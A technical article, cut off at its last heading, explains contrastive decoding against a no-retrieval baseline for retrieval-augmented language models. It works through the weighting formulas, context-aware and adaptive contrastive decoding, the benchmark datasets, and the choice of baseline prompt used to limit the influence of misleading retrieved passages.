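# Contrastive decoding against a no-retrieval baseline to reduce the influence of misleading passages

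## How a retrieved passage changes a model's answer

Contrastive decoding against a no-retrieval baseline controls how much a language model's answer depends on retrieved text. The model runs twice on the same question, once with the retrieved passage in its prompt and once without it, and a decoding rule compares the two sets of predictions to choose each word. Researchers began with rules that strengthen the passage's effect on the answer, because earlier models often failed to use the passage. Other rules weaken that effect, so that a false or unhelpful passage does not replace an answer the model would otherwise have got right.

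A misleading passage can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In *When Context Misleads*, the paper that introduces Intent-Guided Decoding, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a sample of questions from NQ-Swap, a dataset in which a wrong name or date replaces the true answer in each passage. The model answered 91.5% of the sample correctly without any passage but 42.0% with the altered passage in the prompt, although the instructions warned that the passage might be misleading and asked for the factually correct answer. The sample favours questions the model can answer from memory. On KILT-NQ, another set built from the same stock of search-engine questions, the model answered only 37.2% correctly without passages. Simply dropping the passages is no solution, because the KILT-NQ score rose to 74.2% when the prompt included a passage containing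 the answer among some distractors.

### From scores to words

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

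P(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same number to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

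The system must then choose a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin note that most applications instead sample at random from the distribution, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Those flaws matter less for short factual answers, and greedy decoding has the advantage of always giving the same output for the same input. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) uses greedy decoding throughout so that chance does not affect its comparison of decoding rules.

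Greedy decoding also makes the output sensitive to small shifts. Suppose extra text in the prompt raises the logit of "the" from 0.9 to 1.5 and leaves the other three unchanged. The probability of "all" falls by only nine percentage points, to 0.35, but "the" now has a probability of 0.47, so greedy decoding picks "the" instead. Every later token then depends on that changed token.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question. The system adds the best few to the prompt with an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and the model generates an answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe the method as a remedy for several weaknesses of a model working from memory: it can state falsehoods with complete certainty, it has not seen private documents, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training.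 The basic method does not check whether the passages are true. The model conditions on them as it does on any other text in the prompt, so a false passage can also shift the logits.

### The memory prediction and the passage prediction

Measuring that shift takes two runs. The *memory prediction* is the model's distribution over the next token given the question and the answer so far. The *passage prediction* is the same model's distribution when the passage is in the prompt too. In a notation close to that of Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*:

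memory(y) = P(y | question, answer so far)

passage(y) = P(y | question, passage, answer so far)

Papers often call the memory prediction the prior, or the parametric distribution, because the knowledge behind it sits in the model's parameters.

The passage prediction alone is not enough to determine how much of the answer came from the passage, since the model might have given the same answer without it. Removing the passage while keeping the weights, the question and the answer so far the same isolates its contribution. For the first token, the run without retrieval gives the model's unaided prediction, at least under that wording of the prompt. After that the estimate is less direct, and the opening tokens matter a good deal, because both runs have to continue the same answer. Once the output has begun with "Lyon", the memory prediction describes how an answer starting with "Lyon" would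 continue, and no longer what the model would have answered from scratch.

Jiang and colleagues asked several models for the capital of France and supplied a passage that named Lyon. The models answered Paris without the passage and Lyon with it. Similar passages changed their answers for the first president of the United States from Washington to Adams and for the painter of the Mona Lisa from Leonardo to Raphael. These facts are very widely known, so a misleading passage can change a model's answer under ordinary decoding even when the model has learned the fact well.

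### Four combinations of memory and passage

The model's memory and the retrieved passage can each be right or wrong about a question. Jiang and colleagues name three of the four combinations, and the names are useful because a good decoder should behave differently in each.

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Agreement case: leave the answer alone | Resistance case: keep memory's answer |
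| **Memory wrong** | Correction case: take the passage's answer | Both wrong: no good answer on offer |

The labels apply to a model and a question together. If one model has learned a fact and another has not, the same passage produces an agreement case for the first and a correction case for the second.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) gives a rough idea of how often each situation arises. It tested GPT-3, a model long since superseded, on questions about mostly little-known people and things, with and without the top-ranked paragraph from a retriever. GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both ways, 17% only with the paragraph, 10% only without it, and 49% neither way. These groups are based on the model's answers, not on whether the passages were true, but the passages fit the pattern. The paragraph contained an accepted answer for 88% of the questions GPT-3 got right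 only with it, and for only 14% of those it got right only without it. The figure was 11% for the questions it got wrong both ways, so for more than four in ten of all the questions, neither the model's memory nor the paragraph supplied the right answer. Newer models have better memories and better retrievers, so the proportions will have changed.

No decoding rule that works from the two predictions can be expected to help when the model is wrong both with and without the passage, because neither list of probabilities has the right token at the top. If the same wrong token scores above the right one in both runs, it also does so in every weighted average of the two scores. In principle, a blend could put the right token first if it came second in both runs, behind a different error in each. Amplifying the passage's effect could also succeed by luck, if the passage raised the right token's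 score but not far enough. But these cases can't be identified from the two lists, and in other cases the same adjustment only promotes a new mistake. Jiang and colleagues leave questions the model gets wrong in both runs out of their benchmark because they consider them beyond what reweighting the two predictions can address.

### Kinds of misleading passage

Different kinds of wrong passage affect a model's answer differently. *NOVA* (2026), a study of how models express confidence when retrieval is noisy, distinguishes passages on an unrelated topic, passages on the question's topic that lack the answer, and passages that argue for a wrong answer. Outdated passages need a separate category.

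An *irrelevant* passage has nothing to do with the question, and models sometimes disregard it. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in retrieval systems, added ten randomly chosen documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. The additions made no difference on ODEX, a set of tasks that the model already handled well without retrieval. On two other sets, LCA and DialFact, most of the systems lost a great deal of accuracy. Irrelevant text seems to do most harm where the model's own knowledge is weak, although three sets of tasks are too few to establish a rule. *MUDDLE* (2026), in its review of earlier experiments, also cites work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

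A *near-miss* passage is on topic and contains something of the right type, such as a nearby year, but does not answer the question. Tao and Agrawal give the example of a question about when the United States normalised relations with China. Without the passage, the model correctly answered 1 January 1979. With a passage in the prompt that correctly mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered 1978. A passage can therefore mislead even when everything in it is true. Their controlled test used only questions that each model already answered correctly, so any change was a loss. Near-miss passages lowered accuracy in open-weight models and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the weakness is not confined to small models.

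A *false* passage states a wrong answer to the question being asked. It may come from an honest error, from someone who planted it, or from a researcher who edited the text for a test. False passages and near misses can overlap. Another of Tao and Agrawal's passages was written to distract from the date the Articles of Confederation took effect (1 March 1781), but it also says, falsely, that every state had ratified them by 1780.

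An *outdated* passage was once correct. The survey *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) lists outdated information, along with duplicates and template spam, among the kinds of noise present in a document collection before any search. Outdated text is a problem for any method that compares the passage with the model's memory, because that memory also goes out of date. The model should resist an old passage that contradicts newer memory but accept a new passage that corrects older memory, since retrieval is meant to supply such corrections. These two conflicts can look exactly the same in the probabilities. When the passage and the memory are outdated in the same way, they agree, so the comparison cannot reveal the error.

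### Faithfulness and factuality

Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on what the user wanted. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the supplied passage, and *factuality* is agreement with the world. Someone who asks what a contract or company policy says wants a faithful answer, even if the document is odd. Someone who asks a general question and lets the system do the searching usually wants a factual one. The two standards can conflict only when the passage is wrong.

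NQ-Swap is the most likely source of confusion, because some researchers score the passage's answer as correct and others score the original answer as correct. It comes from a test introduced in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre et al., 2021). In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage has the country declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The model still answered "Germany", which Longpre and colleagues counted as a failure because they were worried about models reciting memorised answers instead of reading. The worry was reasonable at the time, since a model they had trained on news questions went back to the original answer in up to 75% of cases.

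Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on the same kind of passage under both standards. It gave the altered answer 63.0% of the time when told to follow the passage strictly, and the original answer 42.0% of the time (the figure quoted at the start) when told to prefer the truth. A decoding rule that increases a passage's influence can therefore score well on NQ-Swap if the altered answer counts as correct and very badly if the original does, so a reported gain on this dataset means little without knowing which answer was used.

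### Recurring datasets and exact match

Four question sets come up again and again in this research.

- **Natural Questions** consists of anonymised queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators took from Wikipedia. One query asks when brewers add hops, and the short answer is "the boiling process". Google designed the original task so that a system has to read a whole article, which may or may not contain the answer. Decoding studies usually make it easier. *AdaCAD* (2024), which introduced one of the adaptive decoding rules, uses 3,231 questions from the validation set, and *CoCoA* (2025), a later method, follows that selection and keeps to questions with short answers.
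- **TriviaQA** holds about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, collected the supporting documents afterwards, from Wikipedia and web searches, and accepted a document if it contained the answer string. By their own check the evidence really answers the question only about 75% to 80% of the time, so even a "right" passage here may be of no use. Models also know much of the material already. All five models that Jin and colleagues tested scored above 60% on it without a passage.
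- **PopQA** has 14,000 questions, which the team behind *When Not to Trust Language Models* generated from entries in the database Wikidata. It deliberately includes many obscure subjects, with Wikipedia page views as the measure of fame, and is a natural source of correction cases. *AdaCAD* keeps only some 1,600 questions for which retrieval had found a passage containing the answer. That selection removes most of the situations in which a decoder ought to resist.
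- **NQ-Swap** takes questions from Natural Questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity of the same type. The common version has about 4,000 items. The replacement is automatic and not always smooth. Human graders working for Longpre and colleagues judged 84% of such substitutions fluent, against 98% of the original passages, so a part of what looks like resistance to a false passage may be a reaction to clumsy text.

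The usual score is exact match, the share of answers identical to one of the accepted answers after some simple tidying. *SQuAD* (2016), the reading-comprehension dataset whose definition most papers follow, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and Tao and Agrawal also ignore capitalization. The measure is so strict that human annotators on SQuAD reached only 77.0%, mostly because of wording differences such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". A decoding rule that makes a model wordier will lose points in the same way, even if every answer is still correct. Some researchers use a looser test; *When Not to Trust Language Models*, for instance, accepts an output if an accepted answer appears anywhere inside it, which makes its percentages hard to compare with strict exact-match scores on the same questions.

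## Combining the two predictions at each token

For each token of the answer, a decoding rule combines the memory prediction and the passage prediction into one choice. Most rules take a weighted sum of the two sets of logits, and they differ mainly in the weights. The weights determine whether a misleading passage gains or loses influence on the answer.

### One decoding step

Starting from the two prompts, with and without the passage, the system produces each token as follows:

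1. It adds the answer so far to the end of both prompts.
2. It runs the model on each prompt, which gives every token in the vocabulary two logits.
3. It combines the two logits into a single score for each token.
4. It normalises the scores with the softmax function.
5. It chooses a token, either the most probable one or a random draw.
6. It appends that token to the answer and starts again, until the model produces the token that marks the end of the answer.

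Both runs have to continue the same answer. If each run generated its own answer, one might have reached "1 January" while the other was already at "1978", and the difference between their logits would then reflect the different wording as well as the passage. Greedy decoding can skip the softmax, which does not change the order of the scores, but sampling needs it.

The second run nearly doubles the time per token. Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, timed one such rule at 0.077 seconds per token, against 0.042 for ordinary decoding, with the two runs taking turns on a single graphics card. Processing both prompts as a batch is faster but takes up more memory. The prompt without the passage is short, so most of the extra time is spent generating the answer rather than reading the prompt. The method also needs the logits, which rules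 out commercial models whose interfaces return only text, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

### The combining formula

The final probability of a token y is a weighted product of its two probabilities:

final(y) ∝ memory(y)^(1−w) × passage(y)^w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the decoder computes the product for every token and then divides each product by their sum. The exponent w is the passage weight. At w = 0, the model ignores the passage and answers from memory. At w = 1, only the prediction made with the passage counts, which is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. Values between 0 and 1 reduce the passage's influence by mixing the two predictions (interpolation). When w is above 1, the exponent on the memory prediction is negative, so the rule divides by that prediction and amplifies whatever the passage changed (extrapolation).

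In practice the decoder works with logits. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log final(y) = (1−w) × log memory(y) + w × log passage(y) + constant

The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, and within one run that total is the same for every token. The two totals therefore add the same amount to every score, which has no effect after normalising. The logits can replace the log-probabilities directly:

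score(y) = (1−w) × memory logit + w × passage logit

Two rearrangements of this line appear in the literature, and they are easy to confuse:

score(y) = memory logit + w × (passage logit − memory logit)

score(y) = passage logit + (w−1) × (passage logit − memory logit)

In both versions, the bracket is the change that the passage made to the token's logit. The upper version starts from the prediction from memory and adds w times that change. The lower version starts from the passage prediction, which already includes the whole change, and adds more of it if w is above 1 or subtracts some of it if w is below 1.

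A weighted average of the two probabilities would also work for interpolation, but it can give negative values when w is above 1. For example, at w = 2, a token with a probability of 0.70 from memory and 0.25 with the passage would get 2 × 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.20. The product form avoids this problem because its values are always positive.

### An example with two dates

Tao and Agrawal's question about China, where the true year is 1979 and the passage mentions 1978, shows what the weight does. Suppose the model is about to write the year, each year is a single token, and only three tokens are possible. The probabilities in the memory and passage rows are invented, and the other rows follow from the formula.

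| Passage weight | "1979" (true) | "1978" (in the passage) | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (memory prediction) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| w = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| w = 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| w = 1 (passage prediction) | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| w = 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| w = 2 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

At w = 0.5, each product is the square root of the passage probability times the memory probability. That gives 0.418 for "1979", 0.255 for "1978" and 0.141 for the third token, and dividing each by their total of 0.815 gives the row in the table. At w = 2, the rule squares the passage probability and divides by the memory probability, which gives 0.65² / 0.10 = 4.225 for "1978" and 0.25² / 0.70 = 0.089 for "1979".

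Subtracting the no-retrieval prediction therefore makes a misleading passage more influential, because it removes the contribution of memory, which would have answered this question correctly. A rule reduces the passage's influence only when w is below 1, which means adding some of the memory logits instead of subtracting them. Even then, the reduction may be too small to change the answer. At w = 0.75, greedy decoding still picks "1978".

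In this example ordinary decoding was already wrong, so going from w = 1 to w = 2 only made the wrong answer more probable. Amplification can also make the model wrong where ordinary retrieval would be right. Suppose the passage had less influence, so that the passage prediction was 0.50 for "1979", 0.40 for "1978" and 0.10 for the third token. Greedy decoding at w = 1 would still answer 1979. At w = 2, however, "1978" rises to 0.80 and "1979" falls to 0.18, because the rule amplifies a shift toward "1978" that was too small to change the answer at w = 1.

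### The reversal point

The weight at which the preferred token changes follows from the log-odds of the two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The normalising total cancels in a ratio, so for any two tokens A and B:

log[final(A) / final(B)] = (1−w) × log[memory(A) / memory(B)] + w × log[passage(A) / passage(B)]

This is a straight line in w. It starts at memory's log-odds when w = 0 and passes through the passage's log-odds when w = 1. The two tokens are level where the line crosses zero. Suppose memory prefers A with log-odds of m, and the passage prediction prefers B with log-odds of p, both written as positive numbers. The crossing is where (1−w) × m equals w × p, so:

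reversal point = m / (m + p)

In the example, the prediction from memory favors "1979" by 7 to 1, and the logarithm of 7 is 1.95. The passage prediction favors "1978" by 2.6 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.6 is 0.96. As the weight increases, the leading answer changes from "1979" to "1978" at the reversal point, which is 1.95 / (1.95 + 0.96), or about 0.67.

Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that whenever the two runs disagree about a pair of tokens, m and p are both positive and the reversal point lies strictly between 0 and 1. With any weight of 1 or more, the decoder therefore favors the passage's token, whichever source is correct. The formula doesn't account for which answer is true, so if 1978 had been right, the decoder would have needed a weight above the same 0.67 to accept the correction.

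When both runs rank a pair of tokens in the same order, no weight between 0 and 1 can reverse that order. A weight above 1 can reverse it if the passage has weakened the preference. The weaker passage had this effect, and the order reverses at a weight of 1.13, so moderate extrapolation is enough to lose the answer.

The reversal point also depends on how confident the two predictions are. At w = 0.5 the token with the larger log-odds wins, so the model keeps its remembered answer only when the no-retrieval prediction is more confident than the passage prediction. Because the reversal point differs for each pair of tokens, a fixed weight will favor the right token for some questions and the wrong one for others. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 seemed to switch answers near w = 0.5 on most questions, while other models switched over a wider range of weights.

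In a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, a compromise token can overtake the top choices of both predictions. Suppose the prediction from memory gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.02 and 0.38, and the passage prediction gives them 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38. At w = 0.5, the third token gets 0.63 and the other two get 0.18 each, because the product is small for any token that either prediction rates very unlikely. A single token's probability can therefore fall outside the range of the two predictions, as 0.63 does here. Jiang and colleagues describe interpolated values as always "sandwiched" between the two predictions, which is true of the log-odds of any pair of tokens but not of single probabilities.

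### Context-aware decoding and adaptive contrastive decoding

The best-known rule of this kind is context-aware decoding, or CAD. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed it for models that neglect what is in the prompt. In their example, the LLaMA model has a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answers "Two" when asked how many times Argentina has won. CAD combines the logits as follows:

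score(y) = (1+a) × passage logit − a × memory logit

Setting w = 1 + a gives the combining formula, since 1 − w is then −a. At a = 0 the rule is ordinary decoding. At a = 1, which Shi and colleagues used for questions where the passage and the model's memory conflict, w is 2. No positive value of a brings w below 1, so CAD in its published range can't reduce a passage's influence below its level in ordinary decoding.

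Adaptive contrastive decoding, or ACD, starts from the other end. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, wanted a rule for cases where the retrieved passage may be useless. They take the memory logits and add a multiple of the change made by the passage:

score(y) = memory logit + α × (passage logit − memory logit)

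Here the coefficient is w itself, which ACD recalculates for every token from the uncertainty of the two predictions. Because w always falls between 0 and 1, the rule only interpolates between them.

The papers on both methods write the coefficient as α, but its effect differs between them, so the two are easy to confuse. In the example, setting α to 0.5 gives CAD a passage weight of 1.5 and "1978" a probability of 0.88, while ACD has a passage weight of 0.5 and produces the answer 1979. Setting α to 0 turns CAD into ordinary retrieval-augmented generation but makes ACD ignore the passage.

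### The passage as evidence

Shi and colleagues explain CAD through pointwise mutual information, a measure of how strongly two events go together. For a token and a passage, given the question and the answer so far, it is:

PMI(y) = log[passage(y) / memory(y)]

Xu describes the denominator of this ratio as the model's prior belief and the numerator as its posterior belief, given the passage. In the example, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.87 for "1978", −1.03 for "1979" and −0.69 for the third token. CAD adds a times this logarithm to the logarithm of the passage prediction, so it favours tokens that the passage makes much more likely. If the passage is irrelevant and leaves the prediction unchanged, the added term is zero for every token, whatever the strength a.

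Bayes' rule gives the weight a more intuitive meaning. The ratio of passage(y) to memory(y) is proportional to the probability of seeing this passage if y is the next token of the answer. The combining formula then becomes:

final(y) ∝ memory(y) × P(passage | question, answer so far, y)^w

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for prompts in general. The exponent, or weight, is the number of times the rule counts the evidence. A weight of 1 counts it once, as Bayes' rule requires. A weight of 2 counts it twice, as though a second, independent passage had reported the same thing, and a weight of 0.5 counts it half as much as normal.

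This offers a reason to count the passages more than once if one thinks the model underrates them, or to discount them if one distrusts the retriever. But the "evidence" is only the model's estimate of how well passage and token go together, so a passage that states the wrong year counts as strong evidence for that year. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) cautions, about the equivalent formula for images, that inverting an imperfect generative model with Bayes' rule need not produce a reliable estimate of the evidence. The same applies to language models, since the predictions from two different prompts need not be consistent with each other.

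### What the formula optimises

There are many ways to mix two distributions, and the weighted product might seem an arbitrary choice. Jiang and colleagues prove that it is the unique solution to two optimisation problems, one for interpolation and one for extrapolation. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q lies from another distribution p:

KL(q, p) = sum over all tokens of q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

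The divergence is zero when p and q are identical and large when q assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under p.

For interpolation the task is to stay as close as possible to memory without straying too far from the passage prediction. In symbols, minimise KL(q, memory) subject to the limit KL(q, passage) ≤ ε. The standard technique is to replace the limit with a price η on distance from the passage prediction and to minimise KL(q, memory) + η × KL(q, passage). Setting the derivative for each token to zero gives:

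(1+η) × log q(y) = log memory(y) + η × log passage(y) + constant

Dividing by 1 + η gives the combining formula with w = η / (1+η), which always lies between 0 and 1. A tight limit makes η large and w close to 1. In the 1979 example, a limit of 0.24 corresponds to w = 0.5, and a limit of zero forces q to equal the passage prediction.

For extrapolation the objective is to stay close to the passage prediction while getting away from memory:

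minimise KL(q, passage) − η × KL(q, memory), with η at least 0 and below 1

The minus sign rewards distance from the memory prediction. The same calculation gives w = 1 / (1−η), or η = 1 − 1/w. At w = 2, η is 1/2, so CAD rewards distance from the memory prediction half as much as it penalises distance from the passage prediction. As η approaches 1, w grows without limit, and all the probability moves to the token with the highest ratio of passage probability to memory probability.

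These proofs give the formula a firm basis and make the difference between its two ranges precise. Interpolation produces a compromise between the sources, whereas extrapolation moves the prediction away from memory, which is sensible when memory is outdated and harmful when it is right. The proofs don't show which situation applies, because each solution is optimal only for a value of ε or η chosen in advance.

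### Where the idea came from

This contrast is older than retrieval-augmented generation. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) used it in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* to improve dialogue systems that answered "I don't know" to almost anything, including "what is your name". They scored each reply by its log-probability given the message, minus λ times its log-probability without the message. This lowered the scores of replies that were likely regardless of the message. Choosing the highest-scoring reply this way is equivalent to using a weight of 1 / (1−λ), because multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change their order. The subtraction also penalised ordinary fluent wording, and the later parts of long replies tended to become ungrammatical, so they applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the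 rest.

*Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) compared a model's prediction from the full text with its prediction from a shortened version. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and later has to repeat her name. Given the whole conversation, the model gave "Alex" 1.9% and "Natasha" 1.7%. Given the shortened version, it gave "Natasha" only 0.0042%. The earlier mention had greatly raised the logit of "Natasha", but not quite enough to put it first. A weight of 1.5 on the full context raised "Natasha" to 20.5% and "Alex" only to 2.2%. On a test of guessing the last word of a text, larger models needed less boosting, which suggests that they already made better use of distant words.

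Classifier-free guidance comes from image generation. Ho and Salimans trained one network to produce images both with and without a label, such as a breed of dog, by randomly leaving the label out during training. They then extrapolated from the unlabelled prediction past the labelled one, which gave images that fitted the label better but varied less. Sanchez and colleagues applied the method to text, where it needs no special training because a language model can already run without its prompt. Their baseline in standard tests leaves out almost the whole prompt, including the question, while CAD leaves out only the passage.

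The name comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" model on the same prompt. They scored each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability to the amateur's, which is the limit of an infinitely large w. This score alone can favour nonsense tokens. In a text about Barack Obama's birth, "NetMessage" once scored highest because the amateur gave it a far lower probability than the expert did, although the expert's was only three in a billion. Their method therefore considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's most probable token. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept this filter but used a finite weight, scoring tokens by (1+β) times the expert's logits minus β times the amateur's. Because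 these coefficients add up to 1, changing β does not also rescale the logits, and the user can set the randomness of sampling separately.

Success on other tasks did not carry over to recalling facts. O'Brien and Lewis raised LLaMA-65B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 51.0 to 56.8, but its score on TriviaQA fell from 72.2 to 69.9. Sanchez and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance lowered the same model's TriviaQA score from 73.3 to 71.8, although it improved results on most of their other tests. Neither experiment involved retrieved passages, so the results provide only limited direct evidence about CAD, but they do show that contrast does not correct wrong answers in general.

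All these earlier methods extrapolate, though for different reasons. The dialogue work, coherence boosting and guidance for text were meant to make the output depend more on what the model had been given. Ho and Salimans wanted a way to trade variety for image quality, and *Contrastive Decoding* targeted faults such as repetition and incoherence, which are more common in small models. CAD extrapolates too. Rules for misleading passages use the same formula with a weight below 1. The methods write the weight in different ways:

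| Method | Symbol in the paper | Passage weight w | Value for ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power family of Jiang and colleagues | τ | τ | 1 |
| Context-aware decoding (CAD) | α | 1 + α | 0 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) | α | α | 1 |
| Mutual-information decoding for dialogue | λ | 1 / (1−λ) | 0 |
| Classifier-free guidance for images | w | 1 + w | 0 |
| Classifier-free guidance for text | γ | γ | 1 |
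| Expert and amateur, finite strength | β | 1 + β | 0 |

For methods that do not compare prompts with and without a passage, "passage" means the stronger or better-informed prediction and "memory" means the other. AdaCAD belongs with CAD because it replaces α with a measure of disagreement that is never negative, so its weight never falls below 1.

Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA's public code differs from its paper. The paper describes interpolating between the two predictions with a weight between 0 and 1, but the code adds a further multiple of the passage's effect. With the default settings the weight comes to 1.5, so a user who chose CoCoA to reduce the influence of unreliable passages would be increasing it.

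## Choosing the prompt for the no-retrieval run

The combining formula attributes every difference between the two runs to the passage. But a prompt without the passage is also shorter, often has a different instruction, and may lead the model to answer in another style. An ideal baseline would remove only the passage's information about the answer. No prompt does exactly that, and the difference between the runs measures something slightly different with each approximation in use.

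| Second run | What the difference measures | What the model answers at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | The passage, plus any change of instruction and style | Its answer from memory |
| Question with an unrelated passage | This passage's content compared with other text | An answer produced beside a useless passage |
| Full prompt, with an instruction to ignore the passage | The effect of the instruction to use the passage | Memory, mixed with whatever leaks in from the passage |
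| Several closed-book wordings, averaged | The same as for the question alone, but less tied to one wording | An averaged answer from memory |
| Full prompt, with passage-reading parts of the network switched off | The contribution of those parts | The answer of an impaired reader |

The last column matters most for reducing the influence of misleading passages. When w is above 1, the baseline only has to lack the passage's information, but when w is below 1, the baseline's prediction becomes part of the answer, so it has to be a good answer in its own right. Prompting with the question alone meets that requirement most directly, and CAD, ACD and AdaCAD all do this.

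### An unrelated passage

Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, run the model three times: with the question alone, with the retrieved passage, and with a passage that has nothing to do with the question. They combine the logits as follows:

score(y) = memory logit + α × (passage logit − unrelated-passage logit)

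It helps to rewrite this with both passages measured against memory:

score(y) = memory logit + α × (passage logit − memory logit) − α × (unrelated-passage logit − memory logit)

The first two terms are the combining formula with w = α. The last term removes the shift that any passage would have caused. Suppose the model tends to begin with "The" whenever its prompt contains a passage, so that the logit of "The" is 1 from memory and 3 with either the retrieved or the unrelated passage. At α = 1 its score is 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, so the shift cancels out. If the logit of "1978" is 2 from memory, 5 with the retrieved passage and 2 with the unrelated one, its score is 2 + 5 − 2 = 5, so the retrieved passage keeps its full effect.

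Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of picking the unrelated text with Llama 2 70B. The scores are exact match.

| Unrelated text | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage from the pool | 56.74 | 81.28 | 43.23 |
| One fixed paragraph for every question | 57.95 | 80.84 | 43.82 |
| The fixed paragraph with its words shuffled | 57.17 | 80.68 | 42.98 |
| Passage most distant from the retrieved one | 58.86 | 81.70 | 44.30 |

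The fixed paragraph describes a mild, uneventful day in an unnamed community. Distance means the cosine distance between the retriever's numerical representations of the two passages. Zhao and colleagues did not simply use low-ranked search results, because results in the top hundred can still contain relevant information. The most distant passage scored highest on all three datasets, but the largest gap is about two points, so the choice of text matters fairly little.

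*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) develops a contrastive method that can also decline to answer. For the irrelevant passages in its data, it takes the passage most similar to the relevant one and keeps it only if the model never gets the right answer from it. Using a similar passage as the baseline would cancel the effect of the topic as well as the effect of having a passage at all. It would also be riskier, because a similar passage may contain the answer, and the decoding rule would then subtract good evidence.

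Zhao and colleagues report better scores than both ordinary decoding and CAD, but their comparison with CAD changes both the prompt and the passage weight. They ran CAD at a passage weight of 1.5, whereas their own rule at α = 1 corresponds to a weight of about 1 if the unrelated passage has little effect. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, they also used the passages that the datasets supply to support the answer.

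In the ACD paper, Kim and colleagues tested the method on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using the top passage from a real retriever. At a fixed strength of 1, the method scored lower than ordinary retrieval-augmented generation on Natural Questions and PopQA with all four models, and higher on TriviaQA with three. The losses on Natural Questions came mainly from questions whose passage contained the answer, where exact match with Llama 3 8B fell from 63.1 to 51.9. A version that sets the strength from the model's confidence did better on unhelpful passages but still lost considerable accuracy on the helpful ones in Natural Questions.

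### An instruction to ignore the passage

Another baseline keeps the passage and changes the instruction. *Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea to make models follow unfamiliar instructions more closely. It subtracts a multiple of the logits that the model produces under a spoiled instruction. The instruction was either shortened and shuffled, removed, replaced with random words, or replaced with an order to do the opposite of the request. The opposite order gave the best overall score with all four models tested, though the gains were small. With OpenSNI, a 7-billion-parameter model, a measure of word overlap with reference answers rose from 48.05 to 49.47 with the opposite order and to 49.04 with no instruction.

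For questions with a passage, the equivalent is to tell the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. But models do not fully follow such instructions. When Jin and colleagues warned five models that the passage might be misleading and asked for the truth, the models still gave the passage's false answer 57.9% of the time on three sets of conflicting passages. An order to ignore the passage is firmer than a warning, but the passage probably still has some influence on the answer.

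A simple model shows what such a leak does. Suppose a fraction k of the passage's effect remains in the baseline. Substituting this into the combining formula gives an effective passage weight of:

effective weight = k + w × (1 − k)

With k = 0.5, a user who sets w to 0.5 gets an effective weight of 0.75, which is enough to turn the correct 1979 into 1978 in the earlier example with the two dates. Even w = 0 leaves half the passage's influence. The leak is less harmful for weights above 1, where it only weakens the amplification and a larger w can compensate. Telling the model to ignore the passage is therefore a poor way to produce the baseline when the goal is to reduce the passage's influence, even where it works well for amplifying it.

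### Averaged wordings and masked attention heads

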